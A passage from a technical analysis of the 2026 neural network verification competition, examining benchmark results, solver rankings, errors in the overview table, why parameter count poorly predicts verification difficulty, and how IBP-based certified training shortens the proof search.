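| YOLO (1 network) | Adversarial | Unclear | Not stated | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs (3 networks) | Not stated | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 grey levels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The solver decided 562 of the 717 instances in these benchmarks, or 78%. Filters affected several of the rows, so the shares don't measure how difficult the networks are in general.

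The table uses the current parameter counts for the residual networks. In 2022 the α,β-CROWN team gave counts four times as large, with 10.1 and 15.2 million for the two CIFAR-100 networks and 14.4 million for TinyImageNet. A parameter usually takes four bytes to store, so the older numbers may be file sizes.

**ViT.** The first of the two transformers had only adversarial training. The second had mainly adversarial training, plus an IBP term with a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.95 or 0.99 for the residual networks. These weights aren't directly comparable, because a network's IBP loss can be many times its adversarial loss, in which case even a weight of 0.01 has an effect.

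Ladner and colleagues don't say how many of the 123 verified instances belong to each transformer, but each transformer has only 100 instances, so at least 23 must belong to the one trained without a certified term. A solver can therefore verify some properties of a purely adversarially trained image network, at least when the network is this small and the radius is a single grey level.

**YOLO** has the best result for adversarial training, with 92% of the properties verified. The property is more lenient than ordinary robustness, which requires a classifier's single answer to stay the same. YOLO proposes several boxes around objects in an image, and the property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the team's earlier experience that adversarial training alone makes networks unverifiable.

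The training loss also had an ℓ1 term, which penalises the sum of absolute values and so pushes many values to zero. If the team applied it to the weights, as is usual, it would tend to tighten the bounds, because every non-zero weight loosens them. YOLO is good evidence that a network can be verifiable without a certified loss, but it isn't evidence about natural training, and the result might not hold for a different architecture or property.

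**Traffic signs.** These three networks recognise German road signs, and most of their weights can only be +1 or −1. Their proposers report 30 epochs of training and mention no robustness method, so the networks were probably trained naturally, though the proposers don't say so. α,β-CROWN verified none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36.

The 45 instances cover only nine images, three per network, each tested at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels out of 255. The instances are not independent, because a counterexample within a radius of 1 is also one within 15. Most of the radii are also much larger than the 1/255 used for CIFAR-100. The architecture makes proofs harder too, because its activations jump between −1 and +1, and straight-line bounds fit a jump loosely. Natural training is therefore not the only reason that no properties were verified. Still,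 36 of the properties have counterexamples, so no solver can verify them.

### Errors in the competition's overview table

YOLO's size is unclear because the competition's overview table, printed by Ladner and colleagues, gives impossible figures for it. The table lists between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs that vary, but the benchmark has only one network, so its size can't be a range. The network also takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, which makes 8,112 inputs.

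The row for the NN4Sys benchmark lists 33,000 to 37 million parameters and the same 1 to 308 inputs. Somebody probably copied most of that row into YOLO's. The error dates from 2025 or earlier, because Kaulen and colleagues printed the same YOLO figures that year.

The table's track labels are also wrong. It puts nine benchmarks in the extended track, but the statistics and results elsewhere in the 2026 report place seven of them, including ViT, YOLO and traffic signs, in the regular track. The table's split of 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks is the same as in the 2025 contest, so the organisers seem to have reused the column without updating it. Anyone who relied on the labels would leave three of the five image benchmarks above out of the main results.

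### How many were naturally trained

None of the large image networks with many verified properties is known to have been naturally trained. The three residual networks account for 266 of the verified properties, and all three were trained with a loss that gave the certified term at least 95% of the weight. YOLO, which was adversarially trained, accounts for another 66. The two transformers are small, and neither was naturally trained.

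Four other benchmarks could weaken this conclusion. MetaRoom, an indoor object recognition benchmark, has convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN verified 93 of its 100 properties. Its proposers describe the networks only as pretrained. If that means natural training, MetaRoom would be the contest's largest set of proofs about naturally trained image networks. But its camera movements are so tiny that these proofs are little evidence of robustness to a change of one grey level in every pixel.

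MalBeWare has three networks that classify malware, each with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN verified 121 of the 150 properties and falsified the other 29. Even the SuperSimple baseline decided 149. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description from the proposers, so their report gives neither the training method nor the size of the regions. If the networks were naturally trained and the regions were realistic in size, MalBeWare would be the contest's best evidence that ordinary networks can be easy to verify.

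VGG-16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters, also has no stated training method. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its properties, but some of them let only a single pixel vary. The CORA benchmark includes three networks documented as naturally trained and six trained by other methods. α,β-CROWN verified only 25 of the 180 properties across all nine, so CORA is not one of the benchmarks with many proofs.

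The contest has therefore hardly tested whether natural training makes large image networks hard to verify, and it has not shown that it does. Anyone who cites the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results as evidence about ordinary classifiers is relying on networks that their makers trained to be verifiable.

### CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet since 2022

The shares of properties decided on these two long-running benchmarks can't be compared directly to measure progress over time, because the rules for choosing their instances have changed too much.

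The 2022 version had 74 CIFAR-100 instances across four networks and 24 TinyImageNet instances, with time limits of 200 to 300 seconds. The team removed every image for which its attack found a counterexample. The current version has 200 instances for each dataset, each with a 100-second limit, and keeps some images with known counterexamples.

The shorter limit lowers the decided share. Keeping counterexamples raises it, because nearly every solver finds them. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and SuperSimple each found 33. Without the falsified instances, α,β-CROWN's decided share falls from 80% to 76% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.5% to 86% on TinyImageNet.

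The effect of dropping two CIFAR-100 networks, the smallest and the one with the most parameters, is less clear. Despite its size, the smallest may have been the hardest for simple methods to decide. Plain CROWN verified 20% of its test images and 38% survived an attack, so neither method decided 18% of them, compared with 9% to 11% for each of the other three networks.

A better measure of progress comes from going back to the full set of test images. In 2022 the team published three percentages for each network at a radius of 1/255, and the networks still in use are the same. For the two remaining CIFAR-100 networks and TinyImageNet, they were:

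| Network | Classified correctly | Survived the attack | Verified by plain CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% |
| TinyImageNet, medium | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% |

Apart from the counterexamples that the team kept, the benchmark's instances come from the gap between the last two columns. Averaged over the two CIFAR-100 networks, this gap contains about 10.4% of the test images. In 2026 α,β-CROWN verified 127 of the 167 CIFAR-100 instances that it didn't falsify. If those 167 are typical of the gap, its verified accuracy on the full test set would be roughly

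29.5% + (127/167) × 10.4% ≈ 37.4%

The attack limits the true figure to at most 39.9%, so α,β-CROWN would leave about 2.5% of all test images undecided. For TinyImageNet, the same calculation gives a verified accuracy of about 20.7% and an upper limit of 21.9%, which leaves 1.2% undecided.

This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the 2026 filter used an attack about as strong as the one in 2022 and that the team drew the remaining images evenly. On the same networks, replacing plain CROWN, a method from 2018, with the best solver of 2026 raises verified accuracy by about eight percentage points on CIFAR-100 and seven on TinyImageNet. These gains don't depend on how many counterexamples the team kept.

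The filtering also makes the networks look harder to verify than they probably are. In the two benchmarks, 20% and 11.5% of the instances remain undecided, but on unfiltered images the solver would probably fail on only a few percent. Training the networks mostly with certified methods seems to have worked very well here, but it reduced their accuracy. As the first column shows, they misclassify nearly half of the unperturbed CIFAR-100 images and almost two thirds of the unperturbed TinyImageNet ones.

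Results from 2025 and 2026 are safer to compare than those from earlier years, because Kaulen and colleagues describe the same networks, sample sizes, time limits and filters for 2025 as Ladner and colleagues do for 2026. Solvers have kept improving, and for 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem that it has already shown to be safe. The team says this can cut running time by more than half on stability proofs for controllers, but gives no figure for image networks.

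### The 2026 ranking

The 2026 ranking includes thirteen solvers. The maximum score was 2,400, or 100 for each of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track.

| Place | Solver | Score | Verified | Falsified | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
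| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

A tool's ranking depends on more than the strength of its methods. Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is right, the drop came entirely from new rivals, different benchmarks and stricter checks.

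Not every entry in the "Verified" column is a strict proof either. NNV and n2v also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Their developers say it scales better to large networks but don't list the benchmarks where they used it. NNV's 93 verified instances on CIFAR-100, more than PyRAT's 88, may therefore include some that nobody has proved.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and left most of the programming to the model. Vibecheck decided 92% of the instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties.

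Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style tuned slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor, though its developers think their version of the search may be new. Most of the benchmarks had been public for at least a year, so the developers could test each version of the code on similar instances. The result is impressive software engineering, but it doesn't suggest that the networks are easier to verify than they looked, because a coding model can reproduce a powerful method as well as a simple one.

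### What agreement between the top two solvers means

When two solvers reach nearly the same totals, each partly confirms the other's results on the instances they decided, since either could have found a counterexample that exposed a false proof by the other. A second program with its own code also makes an ordinary programming error less likely to go unnoticed.

However, the two programs aren't fully independent. They use the same family of bounds and the same kind of search, and both can call Gurobi, the optimiser behind Marabou's false proofs in 2023. An error in a shared component or in the shared mathematics could lead both to the same wrong answer.

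On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN left 40 instances undecided and Vibecheck left 42. Only an instance-by-instance comparison can show how many of these are the same. If none are, running both solvers would decide the whole benchmark. A large overlap is more likely because the methods are so similar, but for the same reason it would show only that the shared instances are hard for this family of methods. A solver built on different principles might still decide them easily.

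If both tools fail to decide a property, that also doesn't suggest the property is true. On traffic signs, Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36, so at least 14 of the properties that Vibecheck left undecided were false. α,β-CROWN, the winner, found 38 counterexamples on TinyImageNet to Vibecheck's 39, so it missed at least one, unless that one counts only within the organisers' rounding tolerance. Some of the properties that both tools left undecided may also be false, with counterexamples that neither found. Others may be true by a margin too small for the bounds to prove, or may just need more than 100 seconds.

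Both solvers also ran on the same 3,373 instances, with the same filters and the same mostly certified residual networks. Their agreement can't correct for networks that nobody submitted, even if more solvers reached similar totals.

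## Why parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty

α,β-CROWN verified all 18 properties of VGG-16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the 2026 contest. This result is the strongest apparent evidence that ordinary networks are easy to verify. The same solver left 77 of 200 properties undecided on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

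VGG-16 dates from 2014, before adversarial training was common. Stanley Bak, one of Vibecheck's developers, proposed the VGG-16 benchmark. If he used the public weights, the network was naturally trained, and the 18 proofs are evidence that a solver can prove something about a very large network trained this way. How much the proofs establish depends on how much the properties let the input vary.

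### What the VGG-16 properties ask

A VGG-16 input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report that between 1 and 95,000 inputs vary. The 2026 overview table lists 150,000, which is approximately the size of the whole image, not of a typical region. The 2026 description gives neither the number of pixels changed for each property nor the size of the changes.

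α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, but its running times were sharply divided. It usually took between 9 and 26 seconds on the first 15 instances, but between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on each of the last three, close to the time limit, which works out at about 1,200 seconds. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT also proved each of the first 15 in about a minute or less, but Vibecheck proved only one of the last three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none.

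A proof about a network with 138 million parameters can take nine seconds because the architecture limits how many neurons one pixel can affect. The first layer slides 64 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, across the image, so changing one pixel affects at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. In the second layer, the affected patch is 5 × 5 pixels, or 1,600 neurons. The patch keeps widening in later layers, but pooling layers shrink the whole image. Across all layers, one pixel can affect at most about 419,000 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons, or 3%.

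The other 97% are constant over the region, so they are stable and the solver has nothing to decide about them. Most of the 419,000 are probably stable too, because a small change to one pixel rarely moves a neuron's input far enough to cross zero. The contest reports don't include the number of unstable neurons for these instances, but α,β-CROWN's times suggest it is low. At least nine of the first 15 proofs took between 9.1 and 9.4 seconds, which looks like the fixed time needed for one pass through a huge network, with little or no search.

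That fixed overhead is a real obstacle. Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 Bak's own solver, nnenum, needed new code to read VGG-16 because it had to convert the pooling layers into ReLU layers. The benchmark was still in the extended track in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026 five solvers (ACT, NNV, n2v, nnenum and SuperSimple) listed VGG-16 among their benchmarks but decided none of its instances. Size affects memory use and the time each bound computation takes, but it doesn't determine how many bound computations a proof needs, and that number can grow exponentially.

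A small network can be harder to verify than a much larger one. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a controller for a simulated drone, and the property to prove is that a measure of instability keeps falling as the drone settles. Ladner and colleagues' overview table lists the network as having 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, but PyRAT and NNV proved none, and NeuralSAT, which entered every benchmark in the track, has no results there. The gap partly reflects preparation, since the time limit was only about 27 seconds per instance and the α,β-CROWN team had built the benchmark. Still, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15 properties of a network 500,000 times larger.

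### Large networks with few inputs

The effective input dimension is the number of input coordinates that the property allows to vary. It accounts for many of the contest's impressive results on large networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
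| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 95,000 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

ACAS Xu shows how much solvers have improved on problems with few inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver timed out on four of the 45 networks when trying to prove the property about distant intruders. The first 45 instances in the 2026 results appear to be the same property on the same networks. PyRAT, which splits the inputs on small problems, proved each one in under three seconds.

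Three solvers now decide all 186 ACAS Xu instances within about two minutes each, including some that originally took days or never finished. The networks haven't changed since 2017, so the improvement comes entirely from better algorithms and hardware. Bounds alone aren't enough, since SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

The networks in **NN4Sys** replace parts of a computer system. One kind, a learned index, takes a database key, which is a single number, and predicts where the record is stored. The property requires the prediction to fall within a given range for every key in a given interval. Other networks estimate how many records a query will return or choose the quality of a video stream, and some of their properties require a larger input to give a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved that all 194 properties hold.

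In 2022, when the benchmark covered only indexes and query estimates, its properties let between one and four inputs vary. The maximum rose to 308 after the proposers added five video-streaming networks. The benchmark isn't easy for every solver. NeuralSAT proved 121 of the properties, while SuperSimple proved 26.

**cGAN** joins two networks end to end. The first, a generator, takes a distance and four random numbers and draws a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. The second takes the picture and estimates the distance. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the distance requested. The picture has up to 64 × 64 pixels, but the generator's five input numbers determine all of them.

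These instances aren't trivial, even though they have only five inputs. α,β-CROWN proved only eight properties and refuted 12, with a time limit of about 17 minutes for each. NNV and CORA, which did well on ACAS Xu, proved none. SobolBox, which guesses from samples, received both of its penalties here, so dense sampling missed something even with so few inputs.

The lattice networks have the most misleading parameter counts in the contest. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of its inputs, takes the minimum within various groups, and then takes the maximum of those minima, so its output at any point equals one of the linear functions. The largest networks in the benchmark have 67 million parameters but only 64 linear functions and two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2.

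The parameter count is so high because the proposer, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, had to rewrite the lattices as ordinary fully connected networks that most solvers can read. Most of the resulting weights are zero. Müller and colleagues list at most 16,000 neurons for the 2022 version. α,β-CROWN took about one second for a proof on the smallest network and 7.5 seconds on the largest, which has nearly 4,000 times as many parameters.

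Ferlez also co-developed FastBATLLNN, a specialised solver that verifies such networks in time polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. He generated the benchmark's networks at random and didn't train them on data, so these 32 results aren't evidence about any training method.

### Why splitting the inputs works only when there are few

A network's inputs limit how many combinations of active and inactive neurons can actually occur. In a single hidden layer, each neuron switches state along a flat boundary through the input space. N such boundaries divide a space with d dimensions into at most

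C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

pieces, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. With 300 neurons and five inputs, that makes about 2 × 10^10 pieces, compared with the 2 × 10^90 combinations that a naive search would consider. The six layers of 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu network allow more, up to about 2 × 10^38, but this is still a tiny fraction of the naive total. For a fixed number of inputs the limit grows polynomially with the number of neurons. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives 2^N, and the inputs rule out nothing.

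This is also why the NP-completeness proofs don't contradict the lattice results. The proofs turn formulas with more variables into networks with more inputs, so they don't show that two-input networks are hard to verify.

For an unstable neuron whose sum ranges from l to u, the gap between the relaxation's upper line and the ReLU is at most (u − l)/4, so it shrinks as the range narrows. If a first-layer neuron gives all d inputs equal weight, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d). This is 10% with five inputs, so a few cuts make a visible difference, but only 0.016% with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

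In a real convolutional image network, each first-layer neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so cutting one pixel's range helps the neurons near that pixel more than the calculation suggests. But it doesn't help neurons elsewhere in the layer, so the solver would still have to cut the ranges of a very large number of pixels.

An image classifier can be easy to verify when only a few numbers control how the image changes, and hard to verify when every pixel can change independently. In the 2022 contest's Cifar Bias Field benchmark, the image could change only through smooth distortions controlled by 16 numbers. An extra layer in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier turned those numbers into pixels. The 2026 distribution-shift benchmark does something similar for handwritten digits. Its 792 listed inputs are probably the 784 pixels of a fixed image plus eight numbers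 that control how the digit leans. α,β-CROWN decided all 72 instances. Results on these benchmarks apply to specific kinds of distortion and don't carry over to arbitrary changes in every pixel.

### A perfect score on a provably hard class

The SAT ReLU benchmark is a useful control because its networks belong to a class known to be hard in the worst case. Its 100 instances are 3-SAT formulas encoded as neural networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated the formulas at random, with 2 to 100 variables. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each decided all 100 instances, and Bright took at most 1.5 seconds on each.

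This does not show that 3-SAT is easy, because the formulas are small. The difficulty of a random formula also depends on its ratio of clauses to variables. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with v variables and c clauses has on average 2^v × (7/8)^c satisfying assignments. With 100 variables and 100 clauses, the average is about 2 × 10^24, and a search soon finds one. With far more clauses than variables, a search also ends early, because contradictions appear after a few choices. The hardest random formulas lie between these extremes, at around 4.27 clauses per variable, where large formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable.

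Manino used between one and five clauses per variable, which includes the hard ratio. But if the overview table is right that the largest network has 35,000 parameters, the benchmark can't contain hard formulas with 100 variables. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs about (v + 3)(c + 2v) parameters, so a formula with 100 variables can have at most about 140 clauses, or 1.4 per variable. Random formulas with so few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable and easy. At the hard ratio, the largest formula that fits has about 73 variables. Dedicated SAT solvers solve formulas of that size in a fraction of a second and become slow only at several hundred variables.

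The unsatisfiable half of the benchmark, where a solver has to give a proof, is probably close to the hard ratio, since random formulas with far fewer clauses are rarely unsatisfiable. Those 50 instances are easy because they are small.

The bounds are almost no help here. In the one-line construction by Sälzer and Lange from the first section, the output can reach n/2 only if the formula is satisfiable. When every input is ½, each clause term is zero, as if every clause held, and the linear relaxation lets each absolute value take its maximum of ½. The relaxed output is then n/2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so a solver can tell the two apart only by splitting. The four solvers with perfect scores can all call Gurobi, which searches over such either-or choices efficiently on small problems.

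SuperSimple doesn't split, so it looks odd that it reported 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas as verified. If Manino's networks behave like the construction above, SuperSimple's bound should land exactly on the limit, and a rounding error could push it over. Rounding errors could also explain its 14 penalties, all on satisfiable formulas, though some may be for invalid counterexamples. Its 31 verified instances are therefore poor evidence that simple bounds can handle hard problems.

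SAT ReLU shows that a 100% success rate is possible on a class of networks with exponential worst-case difficulty (unless P = NP), as long as the instances are small enough. The 94% in the main track therefore can't show that trained networks avoid the worst case. A better test would use one training method, gradually increase the size of the networks and regions, and measure how fast the running time grows, which can't be done with a fixed set of instances and a fixed time limit.

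### Making a network harder without changing its function

An instance can be hard even when the network computes a simple function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, which shows this by making stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function.

The two-neuron example from the first section shows how this is possible. There, h1 and h2 both equal ReLU(x), and the property is that y = 0.3 + h2 − h1 stays positive. On the region [0.2, 1] both neurons are stable, and the linear bound is exactly 0.3. Now replace one of the neurons with

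ReLU(0.6 + ReLU(x − 0.6) − ReLU(0.6 − x))

The expression inside the outer brackets always equals x, so the replacement equals ReLU(x) for every x. But the two inner neurons both switch state at x = 0.6, in the middle of the region. Rewriting the neurons one after the other gives these results:

| Neurons rewritten | Unstable neurons | Best linear lower bound on y | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
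| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| h1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| h1 and h2 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

After the second rewrite, the solver can no longer prove the property without splitting. A single split at x = 0.6 makes all the neurons stable again, but a network with thousands of such neurons, each with its own switching point, would need far more splits.

Li and Nguyen's benchmark applies their tool to instances from the earlier benchmarks ACAS Xu, mnist_fc, oval21 and Cifar Bias Field. They gave the rewritten instances three times the normal time limit, presumably because they expected a considerable slowdown. The 2026 results don't list separate totals for the original and rewritten networks.

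The benchmark has 120 instances, made from 20 properties and 104 networks, which fits 20 original instances with five rewritten versions each. If so, every property appears six times with the same correct answer, and the correct totals of verified and falsified instances should be multiples of six. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided every instance, and their totals of 96 verified and 24 falsified are both multiples of six. PyRAT verified 70, Bright 58, NNV 51, SuperSimple 28 and n2v nine, none of which is a multiple of six. Each of these five solvers must then have proved at least one property for one version of a network and failed to prove it for another version that computes exactly the same function.

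Attacks were much less sensitive than proofs to differences between networks. Seven solvers, including SuperSimple and n2v, which had the fewest proofs, found all 24 counterexamples. An attack only runs the network and follows its gradients, so it depends only on the function the network computes. A proof has to bound every neuron, so it also depends on how the network computes that function.

A solver may therefore fail on a trained network because the network computes a fairly simple function in an awkward way, not because the function is complicated. Natural training rewards only the output, so its objective doesn't distinguish between internal arrangements that give the same answers. ReluSplitter makes its networks awkward deliberately, so it doesn't show that natural training produces awkward arrangements. But it does mean that two training methods could produce equally robust classifiers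 that differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. It also suggests that a tool that simplifies networks before verification could make some hard instances easy.

### Measurements that would predict difficulty better

The effective input dimension is a better guide than the parameter count, and it can be read directly from the property. It is most useful for predicting when input splitting will help. An instance with a high input dimension may be hard or trivial. Exhaustive search is infeasible, but a solver may still find a counterexample quickly or a proof that needs no search. SoundnessBench lets about 12,000 inputs vary, yet CORA proved all 14 of the benchmark's true properties in about a second each. The six instances of the Collins Aerospace benchmark let 1.2 million inputs vary, and four solvers refuted all six.

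Counting the unstable neurons is almost as cheap, since one pass of bound computation is enough. The count limits the size of the search tree, but it ignores how much each neuron matters and how much room the property leaves. The network from the first section with 40 copies of the two-neuron example makes this clear. Its output is y = k + Σ (h2 − h1), where k is a constant, and the true minimum is always k. Each copy that the solver hasn't split lowers the linear bound by 0.5. The table varies only k:

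| True margin k | First linear bound | Copies to split | Leaves in the search tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −19.7 | 40 | about 10^12 |
| 5.3 | −14.7 | 30 | about 10^9 |
| 15.3 | −4.7 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

All four networks have 80 unstable neurons, 40 inputs and the same weights. They differ in one constant, but verifying them takes anywhere from one to a trillion bound computations.

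The difficulty of these cases depends on the margin and the initial bound gap, which is the distance between the true minimum and the first bound. The gap is 20 in every row, so the proof is immediate when the margin exceeds 20. Otherwise, the depth of the search depends roughly on how far the margin falls short of the gap and how much each split recovers. The true margin isn't known in advance, but it lies between the first linear bound and the lowest margin that an attack finds. Instances are hard when zero also lies between these two values, especially when it is far above the first bound.

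In the 2022 CIFAR-100 data from Müller and colleagues, neither parameter count nor neuron count ranks the networks correctly by difficulty. A rough measure of difficulty is the share of test images that neither an attack nor plain CROWN settles. The small and medium networks are both listed with 55,460 ReLUs and were trained with the same balance of adversarial and certified loss. The medium one has almost twice as many parameters, yet its unsettled share is 11.3%, compared with 17.8% for the small one. The network labelled "large" has 286,820 ReLUs, about five times as many as the other two, and the lowest unsettled share, 9.4%. Its loss gave the certified term slightly more weight, which may explain part of the difference.

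The older CIFAR-10 benchmark oval21 uses the same two limits to set a perturbation radius for each image. Its proposers had noticed that a single radius for all images makes some properties trivial and others too hard to decide. So for each image they searched for the largest radius at which an attack still failed and the smallest radius at which a simple bound no longer gave a proof. They then set the radius two thirds of the way from the lower value to the higher. For example, if the bound fails from 1/255 and the attack succeeds just above 4/255, the instance uses 3/255. This makes the difficulty comparable across images, whatever the size of the network.

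The 2026 overview table lists parameter counts and input dimensions for each benchmark, but not the number of unstable neurons, the first bounds or the margins that attacks found. SuperSimple already runs an attack and computes the first bounds on many of the instances. If the organisers recorded those values, readers could see which of the 94% were decided by a narrow margin.

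## How certified training shortens the search, and where it stops helping

Certified training adds a provable bound to the training loss, which is meant to shrink the initial bound gap before any solver runs. It works unevenly. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 instances undecided on a benchmark made up entirely of certifiably trained image classifiers.

### What an IBP loss does to the weights

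Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins m_i by which the correct class beats each wrong class i:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i))

The IBP loss replaces each margin with b_i, the lower bound that IBP computes for the whole input region:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i))

Each bound b_i is at most the worst margin in the region, so L_IBP is at least the true worst-case loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the same construction for any loss that rises with the wrong classes' scores and depends only on differences between scores.

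Gradient descent can lower L_IBP by raising the margins, as ordinary training does, or by narrowing the intervals inside the network. Before the ReLU, the width of a neuron's interval is

width(z) = Σ |w_j| × width(h_j)

where the h_j are the values from the previous layer. Because of the absolute values, two contributions that cancel in the real network add up in the interval.

The two-neuron example from the first section shows what follows. There, h1 and h2 both equal ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. If both get the same output weight a, the output is y = 0.3 + a·h2 − a·h1, which is 0.3 whatever a is. Only the bounds change:

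| a | IBP lower bound on y | IBP loss | Best linear lower bound | Splits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 1.10 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0 |

The true loss is 0.55 in every row, so natural training does not push a down. Adversarial training doesn't either, because an attack finds the same output everywhere. The IBP loss falls steadily as a shrinks, and once a reaches 0.5, a solver with linear bounds no longer needs to split.

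Both neurons stay unstable throughout the table, but the IBP loss can also stabilise neurons by shifting their biases. Suppose a is 1 again and h1 = h2 = ReLU(x + c). At c = −1 both neurons are always inactive, and the IBP bound rises to 0.3. At c = 1 both are always active and the linear bound is exact, but their intervals have doubled in width and the IBP bound falls to −1.7. Either setting would suit a solver because both neurons are stable, but the IBP loss favours only the one that switches them off. A neuron that is off around an image contributes nothing to classifying it, which is one way certified training can reduce accuracy.

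Shrinking the gap shortens the search unevenly. The network in the first section, with 40 copies of this example, needed a tree of about a trillion leaves. Halving every output weight from 1 to 0.5 removes only one of the 40 splits, while halving them from 0.02 to 0.01 removes the last 11, so that a single bound computation replaces a tree of 2,048 leaves. Certified training may therefore barely shorten the search for an instance until the gap is close to the margin, when a little more shrinking can make the search unnecessary.

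Certified training has to shrink the weights that widen the intervals without adding much to the margins. Shrinking every weight would not be enough, because in a ReLU network without biases, halving one layer's weights halves both the intervals and the margins.

This is difficult at the start, when the intervals are enormous. A neuron with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 produces an interval ten times as wide as those it receives, although the actual values hardly grow, because contributions with opposite signs mostly cancel. Seven such layers can widen an interval by a factor of ten million. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the original IBP method therefore raised the perturbation radius gradually over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. It also gradually gave the IBP loss more weight relative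 to the ordinary loss.

Both papers report that IBP gives the best results in training, although it is the loosest of the common bounds. De Palma attributes this to the bound being smoother. A tighter relaxation can change abruptly when a weight changes slightly, which makes its gradient less useful for training. Looseness also matters less in training than in verifying a finished network, because training adapts the weights to whichever bound it uses.

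It is harder to say how much each of these effects contributes in a real network. Ladner and colleagues publish solving times for certifiably trained networks but don't count the unstable neurons in them.

### Mixing the IBP loss with an attack

MTL-IBP, a method whose first three letters stand for multi-task learning, trains on a weighted average of two losses:

L_α = (1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_IBP

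L_adv is the loss on the perturbed image that an attack found. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced the method and showed that this loss is "expressive", meaning that it moves continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1 and never decreases. It never decreases because each increase in α adds a positive multiple of L_IBP − L_adv, which can't be negative.

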